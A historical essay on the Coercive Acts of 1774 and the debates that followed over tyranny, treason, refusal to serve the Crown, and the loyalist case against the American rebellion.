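Parliament passed four Coercive Acts in answer to the destruction of the tea. Each had a reason that a fair-minded British official could defend.

The Boston Port Act closed the harbour to trade from 1 June 1774. Ships could still bring in military stores, and coasting vessels could bring fuel and food after a search. The port was to stay closed until the town had fully compensated the East India Company and the king was also satisfied that people in Boston would obey the law and pay customs duties. The men who threw the tea overboard were guilty of a serious crime, but Parliament punished dockworkers, shopkeepers and sailors who had nothing to do with it, along with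 some merchants who had condemned it. None of them had a trial, and they could not challenge the closure in court because it was a statute.

The Massachusetts Government Act went much further. Under the charter of 1691, the elected house and the outgoing council had chosen the new council each year, subject to the governor's veto. The king would now appoint it. The governor could appoint sheriffs and appoint or dismiss lower-court judges without the council's consent, but he needed its consent to dismiss sheriffs. Sheriffs, rather than the towns, would select jurors. Towns could hold their annual meeting to elect officers, but they needed the governor's written permission for almost any other meeting. The act punished the whole province, including farming towns a hundred miles from Boston, where the tea had been destroyed.

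Most royal colonies already had an appointed council, and British ministers thought the colony's elected council had left the governor helpless against riots. Parliament's method was more alarming. The Crown had gone to court to cancel the colony's earlier charter in 1684, but in 1774 Parliament changed the charter by statute, so every colony with a charter could see that Parliament might do the same to its own. The changes also closed off several ways of opposing the government at once. The governor could influence juries through his choice of sheriff, and townspeople needed the governor's permission to meet and complain about it.

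The Administration of Justice Act let the governor of Massachusetts move the trials of officials and soldiers accused of a capital crime while putting down a riot or enforcing the revenue laws. If he thought the accused could not get a fair trial in the colony, he could send the case to another colony or to Britain. The Crown would pay witnesses' expenses, but a Boston artisan who testified might still be away from his work for months. Local juries had been one of the few protections against violence by soldiers, and the act let the governor bypass them. Ministers' fear of unfair trials was reasonable in principle, but Boston's record was better than they implied. After soldiers killed five people there in 1770, John Adams defended them, and the juries acquitted the captain and six of his eight men and convicted the other two only of manslaughter.

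The Quartering Act applied to all the colonies. In 1768, Boston had frustrated the army by offering it barracks on an island in the harbour, miles from the crowds it had come to control. Under the act, if a town did not provide suitable quarters within 24 hours of a request, the governor could take over uninhabited houses, barns and other buildings and pay for their use. People often suppose that the act put soldiers in occupied family homes, but it did not. It was the mildest of the four acts, and mostly it stopped towns from keeping troops at a distance by withholding suitable quarters.

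### Quebec, the admiralty courts and trial in England

The colonists usually listed the Quebec Act with the other four, although Parliament had not designed it as a punishment. Besides moving Quebec's border south, it restored French civil law, which had no juries in civil cases, and set up an appointed council with no elected assembly. It also let Catholics practise their religion and hold office. For most people in Quebec, who were French and Catholic, this was an improvement on rule by a small group of Protestant newcomers. New Englanders objected partly out of anti-Catholic prejudice. Their better objection was that Parliament had shown what sort of colonial government it found acceptable. Thomas also lists land speculators among those the act harmed, so some colonists had money at stake.

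The admiralty courts, an older grievance, had no juries, and in the colonies they could hear customs cases that in England would normally go before a jury in the Court of Exchequer. The Sugar Act of 1764 let prosecutors take a seized ship to a new court at Halifax in Nova Scotia, far from most owners' witnesses and friends. The owner had to prove that he had paid the duties. If he won but the judge certified that there had been probable cause for the seizure, he could not recover damages from the customs officer. Officials wanted these courts because colonial juries were reluctant to convict smugglers, but jurors' reluctance to enforce an unpopular law was also one of the few peaceful ways colonists could resist Parliament.

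In 1769 both houses of Parliament urged the king to investigate treason in Massachusetts and, if necessary, to bring suspects to England for trial under a statute of Henry VIII. After Rhode Islanders burned the *Gaspee* in 1772, the Crown gave a commission of inquiry authority to send suspects to England. The commissioners could not find enough evidence against anyone and sent no one. A suspect sent there would have faced a capital charge before a jury of strangers, with his witnesses three thousand miles away.

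### How much oppression?

John Keown, an ethicist at Georgetown University, rejects the charge of tyranny. In *America's Unjust Revolution*, published in The American Spectator, he questions whether the rebels suffered any injustice. He treats the British measures that Americans complained of as understandable reactions to open rebellion, and asks whether a few limited taxes on wealthy colonies could be just cause for armed revolt.

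He offers an analogy in which American settlers grow rich on a Pacific island, the United States defends them in an expensive war, and Congress then puts a modest tax on their coffee. The islanders, who have no vote for Congress, throw a cargo of coffee into the sea, burn the governor's mansion, and fire on the Marines who come to restore order. Most readers will probably agree that the islanders have not fought a just war.

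But Keown's story leaves out the events of 1774. To match them, his Congress would have to close the island's main port until the president was satisfied with everyone's behaviour, replace the elected upper house, forbid town meetings, and move the trials of accused Marines to California. The islanders would then have a much more serious complaint than the price of coffee, though they might still be wrong to shoot.

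The taxes and trade laws, then, fell far short of oppression. The Coercive Acts did real harm to Boston and Massachusetts, and Parliament added to it in March 1775 by restricting New England's trade and barring its ships from the Newfoundland fisheries. Colonies outside New England suffered little direct harm. Before the war began, British courts had executed nobody for resisting Parliament's taxes, and colonial newspapers attacked ministers with a freedom few European governments would have tolerated. If tyranny requires widespread and severe suffering, British rule was not tyranny, at least before the fighting.

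### Price on the kind master

The patriots objected mainly to Parliament's power over the colonies. Palmer thinks the real issue for Americans from the beginning was "not the tax" but the authority behind it, and he quotes John Adams saying in 1765 that Parliament had no more right to tax the colonies than a parliament of Paris. Rabushka disagrees and calls the Revolution a tax revolt. The two views are partly compatible, because colonists disliked paying taxes and also shared Dulany's fear of a tax set by people who would never pay it.

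Richard Price, a Welsh-born minister who preached near London, gave the fullest philosophical version of this fear in *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty*, published in February 1776. He argued that every kind of liberty involves self-direction. A person is free when he governs himself, and a community is free when it makes its own laws, directly or through representatives it controls. If another will can overrule the community's, the community is in servitude to it. So a country subject to another country's legislature, in which it has no voice, is not free.

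Price argued that a servant entirely in his master's power is unfree even if the master is kind, because he enjoys his comforts only for as long as the master chooses. He thought the same was true of communities, so he did not need to show that Parliament had treated the colonists badly. He pointed to the Declaratory Act, in which Parliament claimed the power to bind the colonies in all cases, and challenged anyone to describe slavery in stronger language. Joseph Priestley, his friend and fellow minister, had argued more simply that if Parliament could make the colonists pay one penny in tax, it could make them pay their last.

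### Lind and Bentham's answer

John Lind, a lawyer who wrote in support of Lord North's government, replied the same year in *Three Letters to Dr Price*. His central idea came from his friend Jeremy Bentham, who was 28 and almost unknown. Bentham had concluded that liberty is only the absence of restraint, which he and Lind also called coercion, and is nothing positive. On this view, a person is free to do whatever nobody stops him from doing.

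On this definition, every law takes away some liberty, no matter who makes it. A law against robbery restrains the robber and protects his neighbours, but what they gain is properly called security. How free a colonist is therefore depends on what the laws forbid and how well they protect him. Who made them may matter a great deal for other reasons, for instance because legislators neglect people who cannot vote them out, but it does not determine whether he is free. By this measure, a lightly taxed Virginian was freer in the use of his money than a heavily taxed Englishman with a vote.

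Lind had found a real weakness in Price's argument. Price had written that in a free state every man is his own legislator, which cannot be literally true, because majorities outvote minorities. If being bound by a law one opposed is slavery, then outvoted citizens in a democracy are slaves too. Otherwise, Price needs to explain why a defeated voter is free and a colonist is not.

Lind's definition has its own problem, because it would count a slave whose master never gives him an order as free in almost everything he does. That seems to miss what is wrong with being a slave. William Paley, an English clergyman who took a similar view of liberty in 1785, accepted that people could in principle be as free under an absolute monarch as in the purest democracy, if the monarch took equal care of their welfare, though Paley thought this unlikely in practice.

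### Pettit and Skinner

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, revived Price's side of the argument in *Republicanism* (1997). He defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does so, as with the kind master. A law can interfere without dominating as long as the people subject to it control how the state makes and uses it.

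This gives Price a better answer to Lind. The defeated voter is not his own legislator, but he has an equal share in controlling the people who are, and he can campaign, sue and vote again. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests that citizens who share control in this way can regard an unwelcome decision, such as routing a road past their house, as tough luck. A Boston merchant could not easily see the closing of his port this way, because the people who closed it did not answer to him and would not lose any trade themselves.

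Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, traces the idea back to Roman law, which distinguished free people from slaves by whether they were in someone else's power. His *Liberty as Independence* (2025) argues that this was the ordinary understanding of liberty in the English-speaking world until late in the eighteenth century, when writers such as Lind and Bentham redefined liberty as the absence of restraint. In Skinner's account, they did this to answer the American Revolution, and later writers used the new definition against the French Revolution, because the older one had dangerously democratic consequences.

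This history helps explain what the patriots meant when they called a three-penny duty slavery. They were using a recognised theory, however grotesque the word sounds from men who owned slaves. But the history doesn't prove the theory true. Lind and Price both had political motives, and Lind's definition might still be right even though it was invented to defend an empire.

Some modern defenders of Lind's general approach, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that domination matters only because it makes interference more likely. If a master will certainly never interfere, they see no real loss of freedom. Skinner replies that people who depend on someone's goodwill censor themselves to keep it, so power has effects even when nobody exercises it. For the American case, this disagreement matters less after 1774 than before. In 1766, colonists who worried about the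 Declaratory Act feared what Parliament might do, but in 1774 Parliament did interfere, rewriting a colony's government in a few months.

One can also doubt that Parliament's power was unchecked. Colonists had forced the repeal of the Stamp Act and most of the Townshend duties, and Rabushka finds that both measures cost more to implement than they raised. British merchants who wanted to keep their American customers lobbied for the colonists. But these limited checks depended on boycotts, riots and the self-interest of people in Bristol and London. The colonists had no regular means of influencing Parliament, and these informal pressures failed in 1774.

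### Who else could have rebelled?

If being subject to unchecked power is tyranny, and tyranny justifies rebellion, then many others in the British empire had as good a case for rebelling as the Americans.

Most Britons could not vote, and by Price's count fewer than 6,000 voters elected half of the House of Commons. Those who could vote had limited influence once Parliament was elected. In the Parliament elected in 1761, Palmer notes, more than half of the members of the Commons were related to peers or baronets, and ministers kept majorities together by handing out offices and pensions. Dulany replied to Whately that British taxes at least fell on the electors too. This gave a weaver in Manchester who could not vote some protection, but not the control that Price and Pettit ask for. Women in Britain and America were in a weaker position still, as married women usually could not even own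 property in their own names.

The Irish had a parliament in Dublin, but the British parliament at Westminster had passed an act claiming the power to legislate for them. The American Declaratory Act took its wording from that act. Catholics, about three-quarters of Ireland's population, could not vote for or sit in either parliament. Laws also restricted their ownership of land, so they could complain of oppression as well as arbitrary power. Ireland's Protestants formed armed volunteer companies and won legislative independence in 1782 without fighting a war, but Catholics still could not vote or sit in parliament.

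Some colonists had a similar grievance against other colonists. The Regulators were backcountry farmers in North Carolina who objected to corrupt officials and to taxes voted by an assembly that the eastern counties dominated. In 1771 the royal governor defeated them with an army of colonial militia, and six of the rebels were hanged. Some of the militia's officers later became patriots. Hundreds of thousands of enslaved people lived under the kind of power that Price used as his model of what it means to be unfree.

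Bengal is perhaps the most embarrassing comparison for Britain, because by either definition of tyranny its people had a far stronger complaint than anyone in Massachusetts. The East India Company, whose tea the Bostonians destroyed, had controlled the province's revenues since 1765. Bengalis had no say in how the Company used them, and it kept collecting the land tax through a famine in 1769 and 1770 that killed a vast number of people.

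A critic may argue that this list refutes Price's theory, since stable government would be impossible if nearly everyone had the right to rebel. Price's admirers can reasonably answer that the list shows how widespread arbitrary power was in 1775, and that such power was wrong in all these places. But they then have to distinguish having a just complaint from having a right to start a war over it, since being entitled to a vote did not by itself entitle the weaver in Manchester to shoot the excise man.

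The most defensible version of the patriots' charge uses both definitions of tyranny. People subject to unchecked power have a claim to share control of it, and that claim becomes much more urgent once their rulers have used the power to do serious harm and shut down the ordinary ways of objecting. By this standard, Massachusetts had a strong case by the end of 1774. Georgia, whose government Parliament was still subsidising, had a weak case based on its own treatment and had to argue that Parliament could do in Savannah what it had done in Boston.

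## 1774 to 1776: treason law and the people who would not enforce it

In the Crown's view of the constitutional dispute, some colonists had committed treason more than a year before the fighting at Lexington, but punishing them was harder. Somebody had to arrest the accused, jurors had to indict and convict them, and if the courts failed, soldiers had to march. Britain had no professional police in the colonies and no AI systems that could do an official's job, so every step depended on people who might refuse.

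### Levying war

English treason law rested on the Treason Act of 1351, a statute of Edward III. The treasons it listed included plotting the king's death, levying war against him "in his Realm", and giving his enemies aid and comfort. An ordinary man convicted of treason faced hanging, disembowelling and quartering. York (2011) notes in *Imperial Impotence*, a study of treason in Massachusetts in 1774, that a woman faced burning alive and a peer could hope for a simple beheading.

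Judges had stretched the phrase "levying war" to cover riots with a general public aim, even when no army was involved. Blackstone explained that people who pulled down one particular fence were only rioters, but people who rose up to pull down all enclosures, or all brothels, were levying war on the king because they had taken over a power that belonged to government.

This test counted against the men who destroyed the tea. They wanted to stop an act of Parliament from operating, which looks much like Blackstone's general aim. John Dunning, an opposition member of Parliament and former solicitor general, thought the ministers had mistaken a riot for a war. York suggests that Dunning was following the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who had discussed the difference at length.

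The words "in his Realm" raised another problem, because John Adams had argued that the colonies lay outside the realm. Henry VIII's statute of 1543, which Parliament had invoked in 1769, covered treasons committed "out of" the realm. To try colonists in England under that statute, the Crown therefore had to agree with Adams that the colonies lay outside the realm, though not with the conclusion he drew from this.

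Critics of the plan said that Henry's Parliament had meant the act for traitors whom no competent court could otherwise try, whereas the colonies had their own courts. Defenders replied that Calais, an English possession in 1543, also had courts, yet treasons committed there fell under the act. The act's wording better supported the defenders. Edmund Burke, speaking for the opposition in the Commons, thought the threat foolish because it was empty. He told the ministers in 1770 that they had shown their ill will to America and "dared not execute it".

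### The Crown's lawyers decline

In 1769 Parliament asked for the names of people who had committed treason in Massachusetts since the end of 1767. No charges followed, which disappointed the governor, Francis Bernard. The Crown's attorney general and solicitor general were more definite about the burning of the *Gaspee*. In August 1772 they advised that attacking a ship on the king's business was high treason, by levying war, and that the Crown could try the offenders in England or Rhode Island.

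In February 1774 Lord Dartmouth, the secretary of state for the colonies, asked the same two lawyers, Edward Thurlow and Alexander Wedderburn, about the destruction of the tea. They answered on 11 February that it was also high treason. So in the Crown's view, protest had become treason by 16 December 1773, sixteen months before Lexington. The *Gaspee* opinion is older, but it concerned an attack on an armed naval vessel in which the raiders shot the commander. The men who destroyed the tea hurt nobody, and the tea belonged to a company.

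Dartmouth had plenty of suspects, including Samuel Adams, John Hancock and Joseph Warren. The papers he sent the lawyers took their names from town meeting minutes and from letters by an admiral, an army officer and a ship's captain. But a statute of 1696 required two witnesses in a treason trial. It was easy to show that Hancock had attended a meeting and much harder to prove who had boarded the ships, since the men had disguised themselves and Bostonians would not name them. Dartmouth sent the lawyers a further query on the day they gave their opinion. Someone later noted on the file copy that they never made a written report on it.

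Lord North, the prime minister, gave Hutchinson the official explanation that September. He said the treason was certain, but the lawyers had doubted that the evidence was sufficient. York doubts that Thurlow and Wedderburn would ever have found the evidence sufficient, because they wanted to change the colonists' behaviour and a trial might end in acquittal. According to one story, Thurlow also did not trust the cabinet to support him. He supposedly said that the late George Grenville, the minister behind the Stamp Act, would have gone to hell with a colleague before deserting him, and that the risk would have made some sense for such a man.

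These explanations are compatible, and under each of them the Crown's own lawyers were the first people who would not enforce the treason law. They were cautious men with a weak case and an unreliable client, and they had no sympathy with Boston. The ministers instead asked Parliament for the Coercive Acts, which did not require them to prove a case against anyone.

### From traitors to enemies

In August 1775, George III issued a proclamation accusing the rebels of an existing crime. The full text, in Encyclopedia Virginia's *By the King, A Proclamation, For Suppressing Rebellion and Sedition*, uses the phrase "levying War against Us", which comes from the Treason Act of 1351. The king also told all his subjects, in Britain as well as America, that the law required them to help suppress the rebellion and report traitorous conspiracies. He wanted the names of anyone who corresponded with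 the rebels.

Some people still defended the Americans openly. In December the Duke of Richmond, a general and a great-grandson of Charles II, told the House of Lords that their resistance was "neither treason nor rebellion" and was perfectly justifiable. Members could speak freely in Parliament, and Richmond later joined the cabinet.

He was speaking against the Prohibitory Act, which became law on 22 December 1775 after passing the Commons by 112 votes to 16. Mother Bedford's *American Prohibitory Act* reproduces the proceedings, in which North had called the earlier trade restrictions "civil coercions against civil crimes" but said that Britain was now at war and needed the measures it would use against any country. The act banned all trade with the thirteen colonies. The navy could seize the colonists' ships and cargoes as if they belonged to "open enemies", and the captors shared the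 proceeds. Naval officers could also enter captured sailors on their ships' books as though they had volunteered.

In *The Prohibitory Act*, the British Parliament treated the colonists as both traitors and foreign enemies, two categories that fit together badly. A traitor is a subject who owes allegiance and is entitled to a trial, while an enemy owes no allegiance and can have his ship seized. The preamble described the colonists as taking part in "rebellious and treasonable commotions", but the penalties were those of foreign war. They applied to everybody, so a New York merchant who had opposed the rebels from the start could lose his ship without being accused of any wrongdoing. Parliament did exempt ships licensed to supply the king's forces, and it provided for commissioners who could grant pardons. Even so, colonists who thought they owed allegiance in return for protection could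 now point to a statute to show that the protection had ended.

By this time a treason trial was also dangerous for the British government, because the rebels held British prisoners. In December 1775 Congress warned that it would retaliate if the government punished people in Britain for supporting the American cause. Ethan Allen, a rebel officer captured near Montreal, reached England in irons that month, and ministers soon shipped him back across the Atlantic before an English court could take up his case. No American rebel leader stood trial for treason in England.

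### Men who resigned because a crowd told them to

Ten years earlier the colonists had found out how easily a law could fail when nobody would administer it. The Stamp Act required a distributor in each colony to sell the stamped paper. In August 1765 a Boston crowd hanged an effigy of the Massachusetts distributor, Andrew Oliver, tore down a building he owned and broke into his house. The next day he promised to resign. James McEvers of New York gave up the post after hearing what had happened to Oliver. In Connecticut several hundred men on horseback stopped Jared Ingersoll on the road and held him until he resigned. Ingersoll had decided that the cause was "not worth dying for". When the tax took effect on 1 November, almost nobody was left to collect it. Only Georgia sold any stamps, and it did so only briefly.

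The distributors had accepted a paid post knowing what the tax was, and they resigned when crowds came to their houses. Conscience had very little to do with it. Their resignations are good evidence that the government could not protect its officials, but not that the officials thought the tax wrong.

The king appointed 36 councillors under the Massachusetts Government Act, and about two dozen took the oath. Crowds then visited them at home, and within weeks many had resigned or fled to Boston, where the army could protect them. Thomas Oliver, the lieutenant governor and no relation to Andrew Oliver, wrote on his resignation that about four thousand people had surrounded his house and that he signed "in compliance with their command".

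### The jurors

The jurors of Suffolk County, which included Boston, are more interesting because soldiers were there to protect them. On 30 August 1774 the Superior Court opened in Boston under Chief Justice Peter Oliver, Andrew's brother. *They all to a Man refus'd taking the Oath* (2024), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, quotes the lawyer William Tudor's report to John Adams that every grand juror refused to be sworn.

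The grand jurors had prepared their reasons in writing. The House of Representatives had impeached Oliver for accepting a salary from the Crown, while the other judges had agreed to take their pay from the province. In their printed statement, catalogued in the Center for Research Libraries' *Suffolk, ss. At the Superior Court*, the grand jurors pointed out that Oliver stood accused of "bribery and corruption" and refused to act under him. The petty jurors, who would have decided the trials, also refused. They cited the impeachment and mentioned the Massachusetts Government Act, according to the editors' note on Tudor's letter in *Papers of John Adams, volume 2*.

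The judges told the jurors to think it over until the next day, but none of them relented. Boston 1775's *Thus ended the Superior Court* (2024) describes a meeting that morning between Oliver, two colleagues, and General Gage with his appointed council. Gage had considered sending troops to protect the courts in the countryside, but the council advised him to keep the troops in Boston.

Political conviction explains the jurors' refusal better than fear does. Boston 1775 contrasts it with the western counties, where hundreds of men crowded around the courthouses and kept the judges out. Bostonians did not dare try that with soldiers patrolling the streets, so they copied William Molineux, a merchant who had refused jury service the year before at the risk of a £6 fine. A grand jury had already made the complaint about salaries in a formal protest in August 1773, according to the Massachusetts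 Historical Society's edition of the Adams papers. Social pressure probably helped to make the refusal unanimous, since a juror who took the oath would still have had to live among his neighbours. But the jurors risked punishment by a court backed by an army, and gave reasons they had held for a year.

In a study of the court closings, Tristan New describes patriots publicly humiliating officials and argues that they were trying to bring the law under their own communities' control as well as end the Crown's. At Worcester on 6 September, more than four thousand militiamen lined the main street and made the court's officers walk between them, hats in hand, repeating their promises not to serve. Like Thomas Oliver, these officers stopped enforcing the law under duress.

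Royal justice in Massachusetts stopped. Without grand jurors, the Crown could not indict anyone there for treason or any other crime, and by autumn Gage could enforce the law little beyond the area his sentries guarded.

### Officers who would not go

In Britain, a few army and navy officers refused to fight the colonists. Because no crowd threatened them, their motives are easier to judge, though some are still unclear.

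The clearest case is the Earl of Effingham, a captain in the 22nd Regiment, who asked to resign when the regiment was ordered to America. In his letter of 12 April 1775, published as *Letter from Thomas Howard, Earl of Effingham to William Wildman Barrington*, he told the secretary at war that he could not "without reproach from my own conscience" bear arms against fellow subjects in what was "not a clear cause". He gave up his right to sell the commission he had bought and asked only to keep his rank, so that he could serve if a foreign power attacked.

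This was conscientious refusal, which means declining to take part in an act one judges wrong, without sabotage, deception or resisting correction or removal. Effingham told the king exactly what he would not do, offered to serve elsewhere and left the decision to others. He thought an unclear cause was reason enough to refuse, and did not claim that the Americans were right. A person would need much stronger grounds to take up arms on the other side.

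Charles Lee, a retired British officer living in America, did take up arms against the Crown. On 22 June 1775 he wrote his own *Letter from Charles Lee to Lord Barrington*, giving up his half-pay, the allowance for inactive officers, and promising to serve the king against the country's "natural hereditary enemies". The tone is close to Effingham's, but Congress had made Lee a major general five days earlier, and he had obtained its promise to compensate him for any property he lost.

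Admiral Augustus Keppel opposed the war politically. He said he would do his duty if the king wanted him, "but not in the line of America" (Ruppert, 2017, *Those Who Could Not Serve*). He accepted command of the Channel fleet when war with France threatened. Sympathy for the colonists and loyalty to the opposition party both influenced him, and there is no good way to separate them from conscience, but he stated his refusal openly and kept to it.

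Sir Jeffrey Amherst, who had commanded the British army in America in the war against France, is a doubtful member of this group. He turned down the American command in January 1775 and again in 1778. People at the time and since have suggested that his wife dissuaded him, that he wanted a bigger army, or that he thought the Americans could not be beaten on land. Whitworth, in *Field-Marshal Lord Amherst*, finds the refusals puzzling and notes that Amherst lost the governorship of Virginia in 1768 because he would not live there. He plainly did not want to return to America. But in 1778 he agreed to command all the land forces in Britain and advised the cabinet on how to fight the war, which he would hardly have done if he had thought the war wrong.

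Other cases are just as mixed. Colonel James Cuninghame, who went on half-pay when his regiment sailed, had recently failed to get a promotion. Captain James Wilson (not the Pennsylvania lawyer) resigned rather than shed the blood of his "fellow-subjects and countrymen", but he was running for Parliament in County Antrim at the time, and he won. Ruppert reports that 12% of the members of Parliament who held commissions resigned them between 1774 and 1783, against an average peacetime rate of 1.5%. If the peacetime figure is a yearly one, the wartime rate was no higher. Ruppert thinks most of these men were majors and lieutenant colonels who lacked the influence to win promotion and preferred retirement to a war that offered them nothing.

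The officers' refusals embarrassed the government more than they hindered it. A North Carolina newspaper printed Effingham's letter that August, but in Britain many other naval officers were asking the Admiralty for employment. The Massachusetts jurors had far more effect, because they refused together and the court could not replace them.

### Hired regiments

Britain was short of ordinary soldiers. The peacetime army was small and scattered across the empire, and recruiting went slowly in 1775. Some men may have been reluctant to enlist because they sympathized with the colonists, but poor pay and a long voyage would explain much of the reluctance. George III asked Catherine the Great for 20,000 Russians, and when she refused, he turned to small German states.

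In early 1776 Britain made treaties to hire troops from the rulers of Brunswick, Hesse-Cassel and Hesse-Hanau, and later from three other rulers. About 30,000 German soldiers served in America during the war. More than half came from Hesse-Cassel, which is why Americans called them all Hessians. Under the Brunswick treaty Britain also paid compensation for soldiers killed, counting three wounded men as one killed.

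These German soldiers had an obvious advantage for the government because they had no cousins in Pennsylvania and no vote in County Antrim, and most had no choice about going. But the British did not completely trust their commanders. According to RevolutionaryWar.us' *British Leaders in the Revolutionary War 1775-1783*, the German general Wilhelm von Knyphausen was senior enough to take command of the army if its British commander became disabled, so British officers carried dormant commissions that would outrank him.

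Congress tried to get the Germans to decline too. In August 1776 it offered fifty acres of land to any foreign soldier who left the king's service. By the usual estimate, about 5,000 Germans eventually deserted, and many settled in America.

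## 1774 to 1776: the loyalist objections and the peaceful alternatives

Many colonists stayed loyal to the Crown without pay or orders, and between 1774 and 1776 several of them published their reasons at some risk. Most accepted that Parliament had made mistakes but denied that these justified rebellion, and they doubted that the rebels would govern any better.

### The duty to obey

Jonathan Boucher, an Anglican clergyman in Maryland who had taught George Washington's stepson, made the broadest loyalist case against rebellion. He preached his last sermons in America with loaded pistols on the pulpit and left for England in September 1775. In *On Civil Liberty, Passive Obedience, and Nonresistance*, preached in 1775 and printed in 1797, he argued that God commands Christians to obey even a harsh government. He defined liberty as being governed only by law, and so he held that people who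 broke the law to win liberty were destroying it.

Boucher attacked Locke's theory of consent. He argued that if only a man's own consent can bind him, he may withdraw it whenever he likes, and no government will last. Locke had already answered that people who join a society agree to accept the majority's decisions. But Locke also gave them a right of resistance, which Boucher took to be a right to reject those decisions. Boucher himself traced all government to Adam, the first father and therefore the first king, whose power over Eve he considered the earliest power one person held over another.

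His doctrine did not require people to carry out every order. If a ruler commanded something God forbade, the subject should refuse and then patiently accept the punishment. The doctrine would have permitted the Earl of Effingham's resignation but not Washington's command of an army.

The patriots already had a reply to the argument from scripture. Jonathan Mayhew, a Boston minister, had argued in *A discourse concerning the unlimited submission and non-resistance to the high powers* (1750) that St Paul's reasons for submission were good when rulers used their power properly but weak when they were tyrants. Patterson (2025), in *Declaring War—and Loyalty*, describes another reply, in which ministers argued that the colonial governments were "intermediate authorities" with a duty to protect their people from London. This partly answered Boucher's fear of anarchy, since resistance led by an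 assembly did not leave every man to judge for himself. By 1775, however, most of the bodies leading the resistance were congresses and committees that the law did not recognise.

John Adams made the most damaging reply in the *Boston Gazette*, where he wrote as Novanglus, or "New Englander". In his first letter, printed in *Papers of John Adams, volume 2*, he pointed out that the British government rested on the right to resist. George III was king because of the revolution of 1688, so a loyalist who condemned all resistance had to condemn his own king's claim to the throne. Boucher replied that James II had abdicated, but admitted that otherwise only success could have kept that revolution from being called a rebellion.

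### Too little for a civil war

Daniel Leonard, a Massachusetts lawyer, became a loyalist without relying on a theory of divine right. He had voted with the popular party until the destruction of the tea changed his mind. In August 1774 he accepted a seat on the new appointed council, and his angry neighbours in Taunton forced him to move to Boston. There he wrote seventeen newspaper letters as Massachusettensis, which Project Gutenberg reproduces. Adams, an old friend, replied with the Novanglus letters and believed for more than forty years that someone else had written Massachusettensis.

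Leonard went through the grievances one by one. He argued that the Crown already appointed the council in most colonies without causing harm, and that the new rules for choosing jurors copied the English ones. By tolerating Catholics in Quebec, he said, Britain kept a promise it had made when the French surrendered. He added that the tea duty of threepence a pound was lower than the shilling it had replaced, and that the Tea Act would have cut the price of tea by nearly half.

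Leonard also answered the fear that a Parliament able to take a penny could take everything. He argued that this objection meant denying Parliament a power because it might abuse it, and that by the same reasoning nobody could be trusted with any power. He conceded that many of the patriots' complaints would follow if the colonies were separate states. But he thought an honest man had to be sure they were before he plunged his country into a war, especially one it would probably lose.

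Adams conceded in turn, in his sixth letter *To the Inhabitants of the Colony of Massachusetts-Bay*, that destroying the tea was unjustifiable if Parliament had a right to tax the colonists. If it had no such right, he wrote, they could resist, but only by the least harmful means that would work. Adams argued that nothing milder would have worked in Boston. The customs officers and Governor Hutchinson would not let the ships leave, and landing the tea would have made the duty payable. Officials would then have spent the money winning supporters for more duties.

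Leonard asked why the colonists couldn't leave the tea in the shops. He summed up the patriots' position as "lest we should purchase it, we have a right to destroy it". Adams mocked the idea that a tax is harmless if people can avoid it. By that reasoning, he said, a tax on births would be harmless to anyone who had no children. But he admitted that some of his neighbours would have bought the tea. He called them knaves and fools, and asked why the majority should lose its liberty for their sake. The men who destroyed the tea were therefore restraining other colonists as well as Parliament.

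Adams accepted that a people should put up with ordinary mistakes. He thought that only "a settled plan" to deprive them of their share in government would justify a revolution, and he claimed to have traced one back through several royal governors of Massachusetts. The evidence for such a plan was thin. Governors had asked London for more power, but ministers passed the Stamp Act and repealed it, then passed the Townshend duties and repealed most of them, which looks more muddled than determined. The Coercive Acts were much better evidence of a plan than the tea duty was.

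Adams's argument was weakest on the consequences of failure. Leonard had warned that ordinary people usually lose by rebellions. Adams replied that they could hardly lose, because death was better than slavery, but some of those who died would not think they were slaves.

Leonard was the more popular writer. His letters had gone through six editions by the end of 1776, while the editors of the Adams papers found only two New England newspapers that reprinted any of Adams's.

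### "Upstart lawless Committee-men"

In October 1774 the First Continental Congress adopted the Continental Association, a boycott. Colonists were to stop importing British and Irish goods in December, stop using newly imported ones in March, and stop exporting to Britain, Ireland and the West Indies the following September. Local committees would watch their neighbours and publish the names of offenders, and everyone else would stop dealing with them.

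Samuel Seabury, an Anglican minister in Westchester, New York, replied in November under the name A. W. Farmer. In *Free Thoughts on the Proceedings of the Continental Congress*, he objected that the boycott was designed to pressure people who had done the colonists no harm. It would put British weavers out of work, and hurt the Irish and the West Indians, until they joined the colonists in demanding repeal. He expected the colonists to suffer most, because Britain could find other markets and New York farmers could not.

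Seabury was angrier about the committees. If he had to be enslaved, he wrote, "let it be by a KING at least", and he promised that if any committee-man came to inspect his tea, he would meet him with a hickory cudgel. In the full text at Project Canterbury, he also complains about Congress's ban on exporting sheep, which was meant to increase the colonies' flocks. When an army officer tried to ship eighteen sheep from New York to St Vincent, a crowd and the city's committee forced the merchant to unload them. Seabury mockingly invited the committee to see how many lambs it could breed from these sheep, which were wethers, or castrated males.

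The officer had broken no law, yet no magistrate had dared to help him. Defenders argued that necessity justified the committees' actions, but Seabury replied that the committees had created the necessity themselves. Leonard complained that in Massachusetts the same committee-men acted as "legislators, accusers, witnesses, judges, and jurors", and that the accused often learned of the case only when a mob carried out the sentence.

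Alexander Hamilton, a teenage student at King's College in New York, answered Seabury in *A Full Vindication of the Measures of Congress* in December 1774 and in *The Farmer Refuted* two months later. He argued that petitions had failed and that the colonists now had to choose between restricting trade and taking up arms. A boycott was the gentler choice, and although it would hurt innocent people, he thought a community could accept that to save its liberty. In the second pamphlet he answered the charge of lawlessness by arguing that when a government violates the first principles of civil society, the people need not keep to the ordinary forms of law.

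Seabury had replied to Hamilton's *A Full Vindication* in his third pamphlet, collected in *Letters of a Westchester Farmer*. Hamilton had claimed that because New Yorkers set no limits on their delegates, whatever the delegates did counted as the act of the people. Seabury answered that fewer than one New Yorker in a hundred had voted for them. He added that even delegates chosen by everybody would be the people's servants, and anyone could criticise them. According to *Reverend Seabury's Pamphlet War* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2013), Hamilton had little effect on the people of Westchester, who stayed loyal.

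Adams defended the committees better than Hamilton did. He pointed out that townspeople chose them and could call them to account. This was more control than any colonist had over Parliament. But a loyalist in 1775 lacked the protections that Pettit thinks keep an outvoted citizen free. He could seldom campaign safely and had no court in which to sue a committee, so he was living under arbitrary power by the patriots' own standard.

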